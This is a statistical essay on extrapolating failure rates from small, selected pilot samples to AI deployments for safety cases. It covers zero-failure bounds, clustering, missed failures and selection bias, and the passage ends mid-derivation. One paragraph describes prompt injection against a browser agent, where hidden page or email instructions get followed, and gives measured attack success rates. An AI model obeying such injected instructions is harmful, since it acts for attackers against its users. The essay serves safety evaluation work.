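# Extrapolating from small, non-random pilot samples to deployment risk in safety cases

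## What does a pilot contribute to a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965, and fields from healthcare to high-rise building have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

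Safety depends on the setting as much as on the system. The engineering definition that Feakins and colleagues quote ties the claim of safety to one particular use and to "a given operating environment". For an AI product, that environment is largely the people who use it, what they ask of it, and which websites and files they point it at. Before a wide release, the developer knows only part of this. The best direct evidence often comes from a pilot, in which a limited set of people use the system for a while and someone checks what happened. The users, sessions or sites in the pilot make up the pilot sample, and it is difficult to extrapolate from that sample to a deployment that may be thousands of times larger.

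### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scheme that divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result or a log, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that lets us infer the claim from those facts. The paper lists seven families of evidence, including formal methods, expert judgement and records of real use ("operational/field data").

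An invented example will make this concrete. A developer gives an AI assistant to 100 volunteers, each of whom completes 30 sessions with it. Reviewers read the logs of all 3,000 sessions and find no serious failure. The developer now plans a release that it expects to bring 30 million sessions. One strand of its safety case might run like this:

1. Claim: in the planned release, fewer than one session in 1,000 will end in a serious failure.
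2. Argument: the pilot sessions are enough like the sessions to come that a higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one failure among them.
3. Evidence: the logs of 3,000 pilot sessions, with the reviewers' findings.

A critic would probably accept the logs and go straight for the second line. Everything difficult about pilots sits there, in the word "like".

Such a strand is also only part of a case. Feakins and colleagues complain that much recent work on AI safety cases relies on the developer having found nothing wrong at release. They compare this with aerospace, where engineers justify an engine by the design decisions they made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is one step among many.

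### Failure rate, target population and operational profile

Here, a failure is a harmful event that the developer has defined in advance, precisely enough that two reviewers with the same log would usually agree on whether it occurred. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the software-testing term "oracle" for the procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred, and points out that an oracle can miss failures or flag acceptable outcomes. The volunteers' record therefore shows that reviewers found no serious failure in 3,000 sessions, though they may have missed some.

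The failure rate is the share of sessions in the target population in which a failure occurs. The target population is all the sessions that the safety claim is about, which in the example are the 30 million sessions of the planned release. Reviewers can count the failures they found in the pilot, but they can only infer the rate in the target population because none of those sessions has happened yet.

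What connects the two is the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. Suppose that sessions of kind *x* make up a share *P(x)* of all use, and that a session of that kind fails with probability *q(x)*. The overall rate is then the sum over all kinds:

failure rate = Σ *P(x)* · *q(x)*

The *q* terms depend on the system and the *P* terms on its users, so the same software can have quite different failure rates for different users. In Zhao's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were four-fifths of the first kind would get right answers about 84% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the same model would be right about 62% of the time. These mixes are illustrative, and real profiles are much harder to write down because an assistant's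 users differ in language, expertise, purpose and history all at once.

### What a 95% bound means

Nobody can observe the target population in advance, so the usual approach is to use the sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the true rate. If many developers ran pilots of the same design and each computed a 95% bound in the same way, at least 95 in 100 of them would get a bound at or above their system's true rate.

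When a pilot has no failures, the bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. If the 3,000 volunteer sessions were independent random draws from the 30 million, the bound would be about one in 1,000. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such pilots would have at least one failure.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound that covers the true rate over many uses, not the probability that the true rate in this case lies below one in 1,000. Assigning that probability requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the pilot began (a prior distribution), and the result depends partly on that assumption. The true rate could also be far below the bound, or zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. Rates somewhat above the bound remain possible but fit the data less well.

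The more serious limit here is that the 5% accounts only for chance variation in which sessions were sampled. It is correct only if the sessions were drawn at random from the target population, the sessions were independent of one another, and the reviewers missed nothing. If any of these conditions is false, the bound may fall below the true rate far more often than one time in 20, and readers cannot detect this from its value.

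A well-worded claim therefore includes its conditions. Zhao offers a model for a customer-support system, with a hypothetical threshold: for customers who match a stated operational profile, a given version of the service is acceptable only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on failures of severity 3 or higher, per billing-dispute conversation, is below 2.5%. This wording is useful because it fixes the population, the unit, the version and the kind of failure before anyone looks at the result.

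### Severity needs its own argument

A failure rate is the number of events divided by the number of sessions, so it doesn't measure how bad each event is. The phrase "severity 3 or higher" sets a minimum severity for the events counted. Engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (the formulation Feakins and colleagues use), and a pilot mainly provides evidence about the probability.

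*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system can be reliable but unsafe, when its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable, when it fails often but always into a harmless state. Suppose the assistant in the example fails once in 10,000 sessions, or 3,000 times over the whole release. At that rate, the developer has a support problem if each failure deletes an unsent draft, but a disaster if each one empties a bank account.

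A safety case has to argue separately about the worst harm a single failure could cause, using facts such as the assistant's permissions and whether users can reverse its actions. A pilot with no failures is little help with this, because there are no consequences to examine.

### Why pilots are small and selected

A statistician would like the pilot to be a large random sample of future use, but developers almost never run pilots like that, often for good reasons.

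In August 2025 Anthropic released a browser extension that let its model Claude click, type and fill in forms on a user's behalf. The main worry, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them. In tests of 123 attack cases, 23.6% succeeded before the company added new defences and 11.2% succeeded afterwards. That remaining success rate would have made an immediate general release hard to defend. Internal testing was not enough either, because staff could not reproduce the range of sites and requests that real users bring.

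Anthropic piloted the extension with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, who joined through a waitlist. It looked for "trusted testers" who were comfortable with the model acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical. It blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content, and advised users to start with sites they trusted. These choices make harm less likely during the pilot, which probably also lowers the observed failure rate, so a clean record is weaker evidence about users who would do their banking through the extension. Anthropic later opened the extension, as a beta, to everyone on the Max plan.

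In June 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners first access to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, after the US government asked for a limited preview. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put the number of approved customers at roughly 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also justifies releasing in phases on the grounds that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. The preview was partly to test whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Trusted partners are a sensible choice for that test, but a poor sample for estimating how often members of the public will attempt misuse.

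Privacy rules can also cause selection, which then persists at any sample size. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, drawn from existing traffic rather than a pilot, to forecast how often new models would misbehave. They could use only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, and people who refuse may well ask for different things. They also left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, API traffic and any conversation with a file attached. They state that their estimates best represent the conversations that remained.

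Zhao also distinguishes tests by purpose. Debug testing hunts for failures so that engineers can remove their causes, while acceptance testing estimates how often failures will occur in use. Most pilots are at least partly debug tests. Anthropic, for example, wanted new attack patterns with which to train its defences. A long list of repaired faults does not prove that the failure rate is low, because the two are only loosely related. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

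### Four gaps between pilot and deployment

In the example, four gaps separate the volunteers' 3,000 clean sessions from a claim about 30 million.

The sample is small. If the assistant's true failure rate were one in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 sessions would contain no failure about 97 times in 100, so the clean record does little to distinguish such an assistant from one that never fails. The sessions also come from only 100 people, and one person's 30 sessions tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 30 sessions from different people.

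Because the pilot sample was not random, its volunteers may be more skilled, more patient, or more careful about what they hand over than later users. Suppose one in a hundred pilot sessions involved a payment, but one in ten will after release. The developer has then watched 30 payment sessions and is about to permit three million. Recruiting more volunteers of the same sort would narrow the computed bound, but the bound would still apply to the wrong population. As Zhao argues, more observations do not correct an unrepresentative profile.

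Deployment is 10,000 times larger than the pilot. Size alone does not change the failure rate, but the same rate produces more failures. A rate of one serious failure in 100,000 sessions, which the pilot would probably miss, means about 300 serious failures in the release. A developer that could tolerate only three in total would need a rate no higher than one in ten million, and the pilot is far too small to show that.

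Conditions change after the pilot. The developer may repair the faults that the pilot exposed and so release a version that the volunteers never used. Many AI applications also run on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues observe that the application's owner has no control over the supplier's updates to it. Users change too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more within the life of one model than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain part of this. Zhao therefore wants every such claim to specify the version and conditions of use it covers, and the changes that would require a new assessment.

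## How much can a small random sample without failures show?

Suppose the developer had drawn its 3,000 pilot sessions at random from the 30 million to come. The actual sample was not random, and selection widens the interval further, but the random case shows the most the developer could hope to learn from the counts alone.

### The bound after zero failures

If each session fails with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then one session passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* sessions pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

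(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 3,000 sessions this comes to 0.0998%, or one in 1,002. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, the bound is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of a zero complication rate. The paper advises using it for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives 10%, close to the exact formula's 9.5%.

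The confidence interval most people learn first, an estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless when a sample has no failures. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval contains only zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns clinical researchers that the common approximate methods do not apply when no adverse event has occurred.

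The 95% is a convention, and the same clean record supports other pairs of rate and confidence. The 3,000 sessions put the failure rate below one in 650 with 99% confidence, or below one in 4,300 with 50% confidence, so a claimed rate is incomplete without its confidence level. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, raise this problem in nuclear engineering, where analysts may run a computer model of a reactor 59 times with randomly drawn parameters. The number 59 comes from the same formula. Since 1 − 0.95^59 is just over 0.95, there is a 95% chance that at least one run lands among the worst 5% of outcomes, but only a 70% chance that one lands among the worst 2%. Pál and Makai propose a test case in which 1% of the reactor's possible states breach a safety limit. By the formula, 59 random runs would miss all of those states about 55% of the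 time.

When reviewers do find a failure, the left-hand side of the equation gets longer. After one failure, the bound is the rate at which a sample would contain no more than one failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* · *p* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

For a large random sample of *n* cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 4.74/*n* after one failure and 6.30/*n* after two. These figures approximate the Clopper–Pearson, or exact binomial, bound, which applies to any number of failures.

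| Failures found in 3,000 sessions | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures in 30 million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n*, about 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n*, about 1 in 630 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n*, about 1 in 480 | 63,000 |

A single failure raises the bound by more than half. To claim a bound of one in 1,000, a developer would then need about 4,740 sessions with one failure, or about 6,300 with two.

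### From a rate to a number of failures

The 30,000 in the table's first row is the largest expected number of failures that the bound allows, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using a 95% bound to be conservative can backfire when the bound is used in further predictions or decisions. For example, if the developer compared 30,000 with the known failure count of its older product, it would penalise the new assistant for having a short record.

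There are two different things to project from a failure rate. One is the expected number of failures in *N* sessions, which is simply *N* · *p*. The other is the chance of at least one failure, for which Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), give the formula

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *N* · *p* is small, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are nearly equal. At a failure rate of one in 300 million, the release would have 0.1 expected failures and a 9.5% chance of at least one. At one in 30 million, it would have one expected failure and a 63% chance of at least one. At higher rates, the chance levels off just below 100% while the expected number keeps rising, so the chance is nearly the same for a release with ten expected failures as for one with 30,000.

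Whether the safety claim should be about the number of failures or the chance of any failure at all depends on severity. If each failure harms one user in a way the developer can put right, the number matters. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the chance of any failure must be small, which is why aviation requires such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

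The assistant's developer would need an enormous pilot to support claims of this kind. To bound the expected number of failures at one, the developer must show a failure rate below one in 30 million, which by the rule of three takes 90 million sessions without a failure. This is three times the size of the release, and the ratio would be the same for a release of any size. To claim at most a 5% chance of any failure, the developer would need about 1.75 billion clean sessions, or roughly 59 releases of this size. The nuclear engineers' figure of 59 reappears here because the calculation is the same, with a whole release in place of a single run. By the same calculation, the actual pilot's 3,000 clean sessions support a claim of at most a 5% chance of failure only for the next 51 sessions.

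### Thirty sessions from one person

The analysis so far treats every session as an independent draw, but each user in the pilot contributed 30 sessions. If some quirk of a user's setup triggers a failure once, it will probably do so again. A user without the quirk contributes 30 failure-free sessions, and the last 20 add little evidence beyond the first ten.

Survey statisticians deal with this by computing an effective sample size, the number of independent random observations that would carry as much information as the sample in hand. With *m* sessions from each user, it is

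*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's sessions are. For rare failures ρ has a fairly intuitive meaning. It is roughly the chance that another session by the same user fails, given that one already has. If ρ is 0, all 3,000 sessions count in full. If ρ is 1, each user's sessions either all pass or all fail, so the pilot is worth only 100 sessions and the bound is about 3%. A value of 0.1 doesn't sound like much, but it makes the divisor 3.9. That leaves about 769 effective sessions and a bound of 0.39%, which allows about 117,000 failures in the release.

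The developer can't estimate ρ from its own logs. Estimating it requires comparing how often two failures fall on the same user with how often that would happen by chance. With no failures to compare, every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. The developer has to borrow a value from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier version's failures, and then argue that the new system's failures would cluster in the same way.

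The formula is also only a rule of thumb here, because it comes from the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures. Suppose one session in ten fails for a small group of users, and none fail for anyone else. Then ρ is about 0.1, as before, but an exact calculation gives a bound of 0.31% instead of the formula's 0.39%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about ρ.

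The formula is most useful for planning the pilot. With ρ at 0.1, three sessions from each of 1,000 people would be equivalent to 2,500 independent sessions. The original 100 volunteers could never provide the equivalent of more than 1,000 (the number of users divided by ρ), however many sessions they completed.

### Failures that reviewers miss

Suppose that the reviewers detect only 80% of the real failures in the logs they read. This share is the grader sensitivity, whether the grader is a person or a program. Detected failures then occur at a rate of 0.8 · *p*. Finding none gives an upper bound on that rate, which the developer has to divide by 0.8 to get the bound on *p*. This raises the bound, already adjusted for clustering, from 0.39% to 0.49%, or at most about 146,000 failures in the release. With independent sessions and perfect reviewers, the bound from the same 3,000 clean sessions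 was 30,000 failures.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report on how far self-driving cars must travel to demonstrate their safety, Kalra and Paddock make a similar correction to human drivers' record. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, but one study suggests that a quarter of injuries go unreported, so the true rate may be 103. A corresponding adjustment raises the crash rate from 190 to 382. The missing reports in their case make the human benchmark look too good, rather than the new system, as they do in a pilot.

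A developer can measure sensitivity by planting known failures in the logs and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the exact binomial method gives a lower 95% bound of about 68%. The estimate also applies only to failures like the planted ones. Dividing by 0.8 assumes that every failure has the same chance of going unnoticed, but reviewers may be unable to recognise a whole class of failures. For example, if no reviewer reads Turkish, the sensitivity for cases where the assistant gives away a user's password in Turkish may be close to zero, and the pilot then sets no useful limit on how often this happens.

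More testing doesn't solve this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their 1993 argument and observe that fast, cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But as test cases become less scarce, other doubts become more important, including whether the test oracle that judges each outcome is trustworthy. Butler and Finelli had already noted that checking an output often takes much longer than producing it. An AI developer can generate a million simulated sessions and have a model grade them, but if the model can't detect a certain kind of failure, none of the million results will show it.

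### Limits known from aircraft and cars

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, worked out the consequences of this arithmetic for flight software long before anyone applied it to language models. They considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testing until the first failure would therefore take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel, and one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

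Fixing bugs and projecting the trend in failures forward does not remove the need for very long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as engineers removed six bugs. Extending that trend to the required level meant removing 23 bugs, and the last would take an expected 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern of diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed early. The remaining faults take longer and longer to find, and fixing each one improves the system less.

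Littlewood and Strigini also show that, for an observer with no prior view of a program's reliability, a program that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. Such an observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Someone with good independent reasons to expect high reliability could start with more confidence, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons and very little from the test.

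The best-known example is Kalra and Paddock's calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This is the rule of three, with miles in place of sessions. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than putting an upper bound on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

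The conclusion depends heavily on which failures are counted. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) quotes Peter Bishop's reading of the same RAND calculations, which is that about a million miles would be enough for crashes of any kind, and that 100 cars could drive that in a year. Thomas accepts the calculation on the condition that the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. On the same list, Phil Koopman described the RAND work as dated. Ladkin (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that neither the questions nor the calculations were out of date, though he was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of the 1993 papers.

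These results don't set a universal limit on how low a failure probability can be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini argued that each combination of claim and confidence requires a certain amount of failure-free operation, which is sometimes more than anyone can obtain. Readers often credit them with a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, but in their 2011 article they deny having set one. AI developers have it easier than aircraft makers in one respect, since sessions are short and thousands can run at once. A popular assistant might get through 90 million sessions quite quickly, but only if it were already on general release.

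### Bounds and projections in recent AI work

Safety benchmarks often use one to three answers per prompt, but three answers without a failure leave a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate for that prompt. A hundred answers without a failure lower the bound to 3%. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 90 prompts from a safety benchmark and used the measured failure rates to project the number of incidents per 100,000 queries. On the strictest definition of failure, which counts only harmful output, Google's Gemma 3N E4B would produce 5,361 incidents and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would produce 1,262. Gemma's failure rate was therefore about 4 times as high as GPT-OSS-20B's. The ratio rose to 11 when Broadwater also counted failures to refuse, then fell to 2.5 when gibberish was added, because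 GPT-OSS-20B produced far more gibberish.

Broadwater offers the multiplication as a first approximation and warns that correlated answers would make the intervals too narrow. The results are also hard to read as deployment figures because all 100,000 queries are assumed to resemble the benchmark's risky requests, which would be much rarer in ordinary traffic. The method also doesn't help with a pilot like the volunteers', which had no failures. Multiplying an observed rate of zero by thirty million gives zero, so the developer has to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead.

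In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) build the bound into an approval rule. They study fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. Repeating a fine-tuning procedure with a new random seed usually produces a model that works, but occasionally produces one that does no better than guessing. They examined the published documentation for 300 fine-tuned models. Only three included results from more than one training run, and none included how often a run fails.

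One proposal is a "recipe card", on which the publisher states, before the first run, the score that counts as a pass, the share of failed runs it will tolerate and the confidence it requires. The card then reports the exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate. The verdict is "established" if the bound is within the tolerance and "not established" otherwise. With a tolerance of 10% and 90% confidence, an "established" verdict requires at least 22 runs, even if none fail. Five runs without a failure give a bound of 37% at the same confidence. A tolerance of 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 runs without a failure, and a tolerance of 1% with 99% confidence requires 459.

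Choi and colleagues tested the rule on 36 recipes and ran each one 59 times. Approving every recipe with a good enough average score let through 27, and 15 of those had failed in more than one run in ten. The recipe card approved nine recipes, none of them among the 15. A simpler rule, which approves a recipe whenever its observed failure share is within the tolerance, did reasonably well with all 59 runs. With only five runs, it approved 19 recipes, because under that rule five runs without a failure count as a zero failure rate.

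A test this cautious can fail to approve a recipe that meets the tolerance. With 59 runs, a recipe with a true failure rate of 5%, well within the 10% tolerance, would pass only about 40% of the time. One of the tested recipes failed three times in 59, which gave a bound of 11%, so it wasn't approved. Choi and colleagues rightly insist that "not established" doesn't mean "bad", and the same applies to an assistant whose pilot was too small for its target.

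Fixing the number of runs in advance matters for pilots too. Each attempt carries a chance of wrongful approval, and the overall chance grows if the developer keeps trying. Suppose a developer runs a pilot of 3,000 sessions, finds a failure, applies a patch that does nothing, and starts the count again. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000 sessions, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten such pilots has no failures. Presenting only that pilot would be badly misleading, so safety cases should report every attempt.

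None of this determines what failure rate is low enough. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that no major framework for regulating AI, including the EU's AI Act, gives a numerical limit for acceptable risk. They want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability before systems are statistically tested against it, as in aviation. With recipe cards, the publisher chooses this limit, and the card records who chose it and who accepted it on behalf of the people affected.

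One of Choi and colleagues' approved procedures trained a small language model, BERT-base, to detect made-up answers to questions. It had no failures in 59 runs, which gave an upper bound of 3.8% on its failure rate. They also applied the same procedure to dialogues, where it failed in 20 of 29 runs.

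## How much wider is the interval when the sample was selected?

The developer's 3,000 sessions with no observed failures give an upper bound of 0.49% on the failure rate, after allowing for repeat users and for reviewers who miss one failure in five. This bound assumes that the sessions were selected at random, but they came from 100 volunteers, who may avoid or never need the tasks on which the assistant fails. How much this widens the interval depends on what the developer is willing to assume about the selection.

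### The worst case

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, begins with no assumption at all about why some outcomes are missing. The method splits the deployed failure rate into a part that the developer saw and a part that it didn't. If *f* is the share of sessions observed, then

deployed rate = *f* · (rate among observed sessions) + (1 − *f*) · (rate among unobserved sessions)

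If the pilot counts as part of the release, *f* is 3,000 out of 30 million, or one in 10,000. The observed sessions had no failures, so the first term is zero. The logs contain no information about the unobserved sessions, whose failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The deployed rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 99.99%.

Adding more sessions barely lowers the upper bound. Ten times as many would lower it to 99.9%, and the developer would have to observe half of the release to lower it to 50%.

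The worst case is less severe when a developer invites people at random and most of them accept. If it invited 125 future users and 100 joined, about a fifth of the invited sessions would be missing. Even if all of those had failed, the failure rate would be around 20%, plus some sampling error. Imbens and Manski, in *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, show how to attach a confidence level to this kind of range. But to support a claim of 1% this way, more than 99% of the people invited would have to take part, and few product pilots can get close to that.

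So the developer has to assume something. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Treating the volunteers as a random sample lowers the upper bound from 99.99% to 0.49%, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the assumption.

### A correlation of −0.0003

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, however the sample came about:

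sample average − population average = *r* · √((1 − *f*)/*f*) · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. The first term, *r*, is the correlation across all 30 million sessions between being in the pilot and failing. It is zero on average under random sampling, and negative if failing sessions are less likely than others to be in the pilot. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded outcomes are correct.

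Suppose the assistant really fails once in 1,000 sessions, and the pilot contains no failures. The error on the left is then 0 − 0.001. For a yes/no outcome with rate *p*, σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which here is 0.0316. With *f* at one in 10,000, the square root in the middle is almost exactly 100. This gives

−0.001 = *r* · 100 · 0.0316, so *r* ≈ −0.0003

At a correlation of −0.0003, the most negative value *r* can take in this example, the pilot contains none of the 30,000 failures. Meng shows that for a yes/no outcome, the possible correlations shrink towards zero when the outcome is rare or the sample is a tiny part of the population. A small *r* therefore doesn't show that the pilot included a representative share of the failures.

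A random sample would often produce a correlation of about 0.0002 in either direction. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, it would also miss every failure 5% of the time, so the developer couldn't distinguish selection from bad luck even if it knew the true rate. At a rate of one in 100, a correlation of only −0.001 would still hide every failure, but a random sample of this size would miss them all less than once in a trillion pilots.

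Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In data from a large national survey, the correlation between taking part and planning to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. If the race were tied and 1% of eligible voters responded, that correlation would reduce Trump supporters' share of respondents from 50% to 47.5%. The answers of those 2.3 million respondents would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. An analyst who treated all 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when the real one was about 5.

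For a fixed correlation, the error relative to that of a random sample grows with the square root of the population size, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations. That growth would be large for a release 10,000 times the size of its pilot, but the correlation is unlikely to stay fixed as the population grows. If the developer kept the same volunteers and planned for 300 million sessions instead of 30 million, the correlation at which the pilot misses every failure would shrink from −0.0003 to −0.0001, but the error would still be one failure in 1,000 sessions. The correlation is therefore an awkward scale for judging how selective a pilot was.

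The developer also can't compute *r* from its logs. The logs cover only people in the sample, so inclusion doesn't vary and can't be correlated with the outcome. Meng could estimate *r* for Trump's support only because the election later revealed his actual vote share.

### When the truth turned up: vaccination surveys

COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians another chance to compare surveys with an official count. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses, and three online surveys asked American adults whether they had had one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared the answers with the count. The comparison could show how large the correlation in Meng's formula becomes in serious, well-funded surveys, though it could not test the formula itself, which is an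 identity.

In May 2021, the largest survey, by Facebook and the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, had about 250,000 respondents a week and overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 respondents per wave, was 14 points too high. An Axios and Ipsos poll with about 1,000 respondents per wave was off by 4.2 points, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. For one week in April, a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been about as accurate as the Facebook survey. In a survey of that size, a correlation of about 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to produce an error of 17 points. Meng points out that collecting more data with this kind of bias makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

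Bradley and colleagues credit the Axios–Ipsos poll's accuracy to how it recruited people. Small size alone doesn't explain it, because two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they examined also missed the benchmark. Ipsos drew its panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The Census Bureau could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which it had an email address or mobile number, and the Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users.

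The errors were a few points in January and grew through the spring, so measuring a pilot's bias once and then subtracting it may not work. Bradley and colleagues point out that the errors could have grown even if nobody's habits of answering surveys changed. Once vaccination depended more on people's choices than on their eligibility, the people who chose it may increasingly have been the people who answer surveys. An assistant's users could shift in the same way if careful users learn to avoid its weak spots and careless ones don't.

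*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply, objects that the correlation framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias and does not help anyone judge whether a survey is good for other purposes, such as tracking trends. The first objection is partly about terminology. Bradley and colleagues calculate the correlation from the total error, so it also includes the effects of question wording, and they concede that this makes it a general index of data quality and no longer strictly a correlation. In a pilot, the same calculation would combine the effects of selection with failures that reviewers missed. On trends, they reply that the two big surveys also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising.

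Surveys in India and Germany show the same pattern as those in the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India. The larger one (median 25,000 respondents) overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 points on average, and the smaller one (median 2,700) overestimated it by 14. In Germany, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official rate, and the median error was 9.8 points. Twenty-four of those 29 were too high and five were too low. Seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated the rate, so even the direction of the bias was hard to predict.

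### Assuming a selection ratio

A developer probably knows something about how its pilot volunteers were selected, but not enough to treat them as a random sample. It could instead assume a limit on how uneven the selection was. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, assume that every member of the population had some chance of entering the sample, and that all these chances lie between two stated values. They then find the lowest and highest population averages that fit the data. Their example is a sample of needles from a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

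To get the highest failure rate, the calculation gives every failure the largest permitted weight and every success the smallest. With 3,000 successes and no failures, every weighting gives zero, so the developer has to apply the assumption to the pilot's upper confidence bound instead.

Let Λ (lambda) be the selection ratio, the largest factor by which failing sessions may be under-represented in the pilot relative to non-failing ones. If Λ is 10, a session that would fail is at worst a tenth as likely to enter the pilot as one that wouldn't. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *u* the pilot's bound. Odds make the derivation easy, where the odds of failure are the failures divided by the non-failures. Selection can shrink the odds in the pilot to no less than 1/Λ of the odds in the release, and the pilot has shown that its own odds are at most *u*/(1 − *u*). It follows that

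*p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ Λ · *u*/(1 − *u*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≤ Λ*u* / (1 − *u* + Λ*u*)

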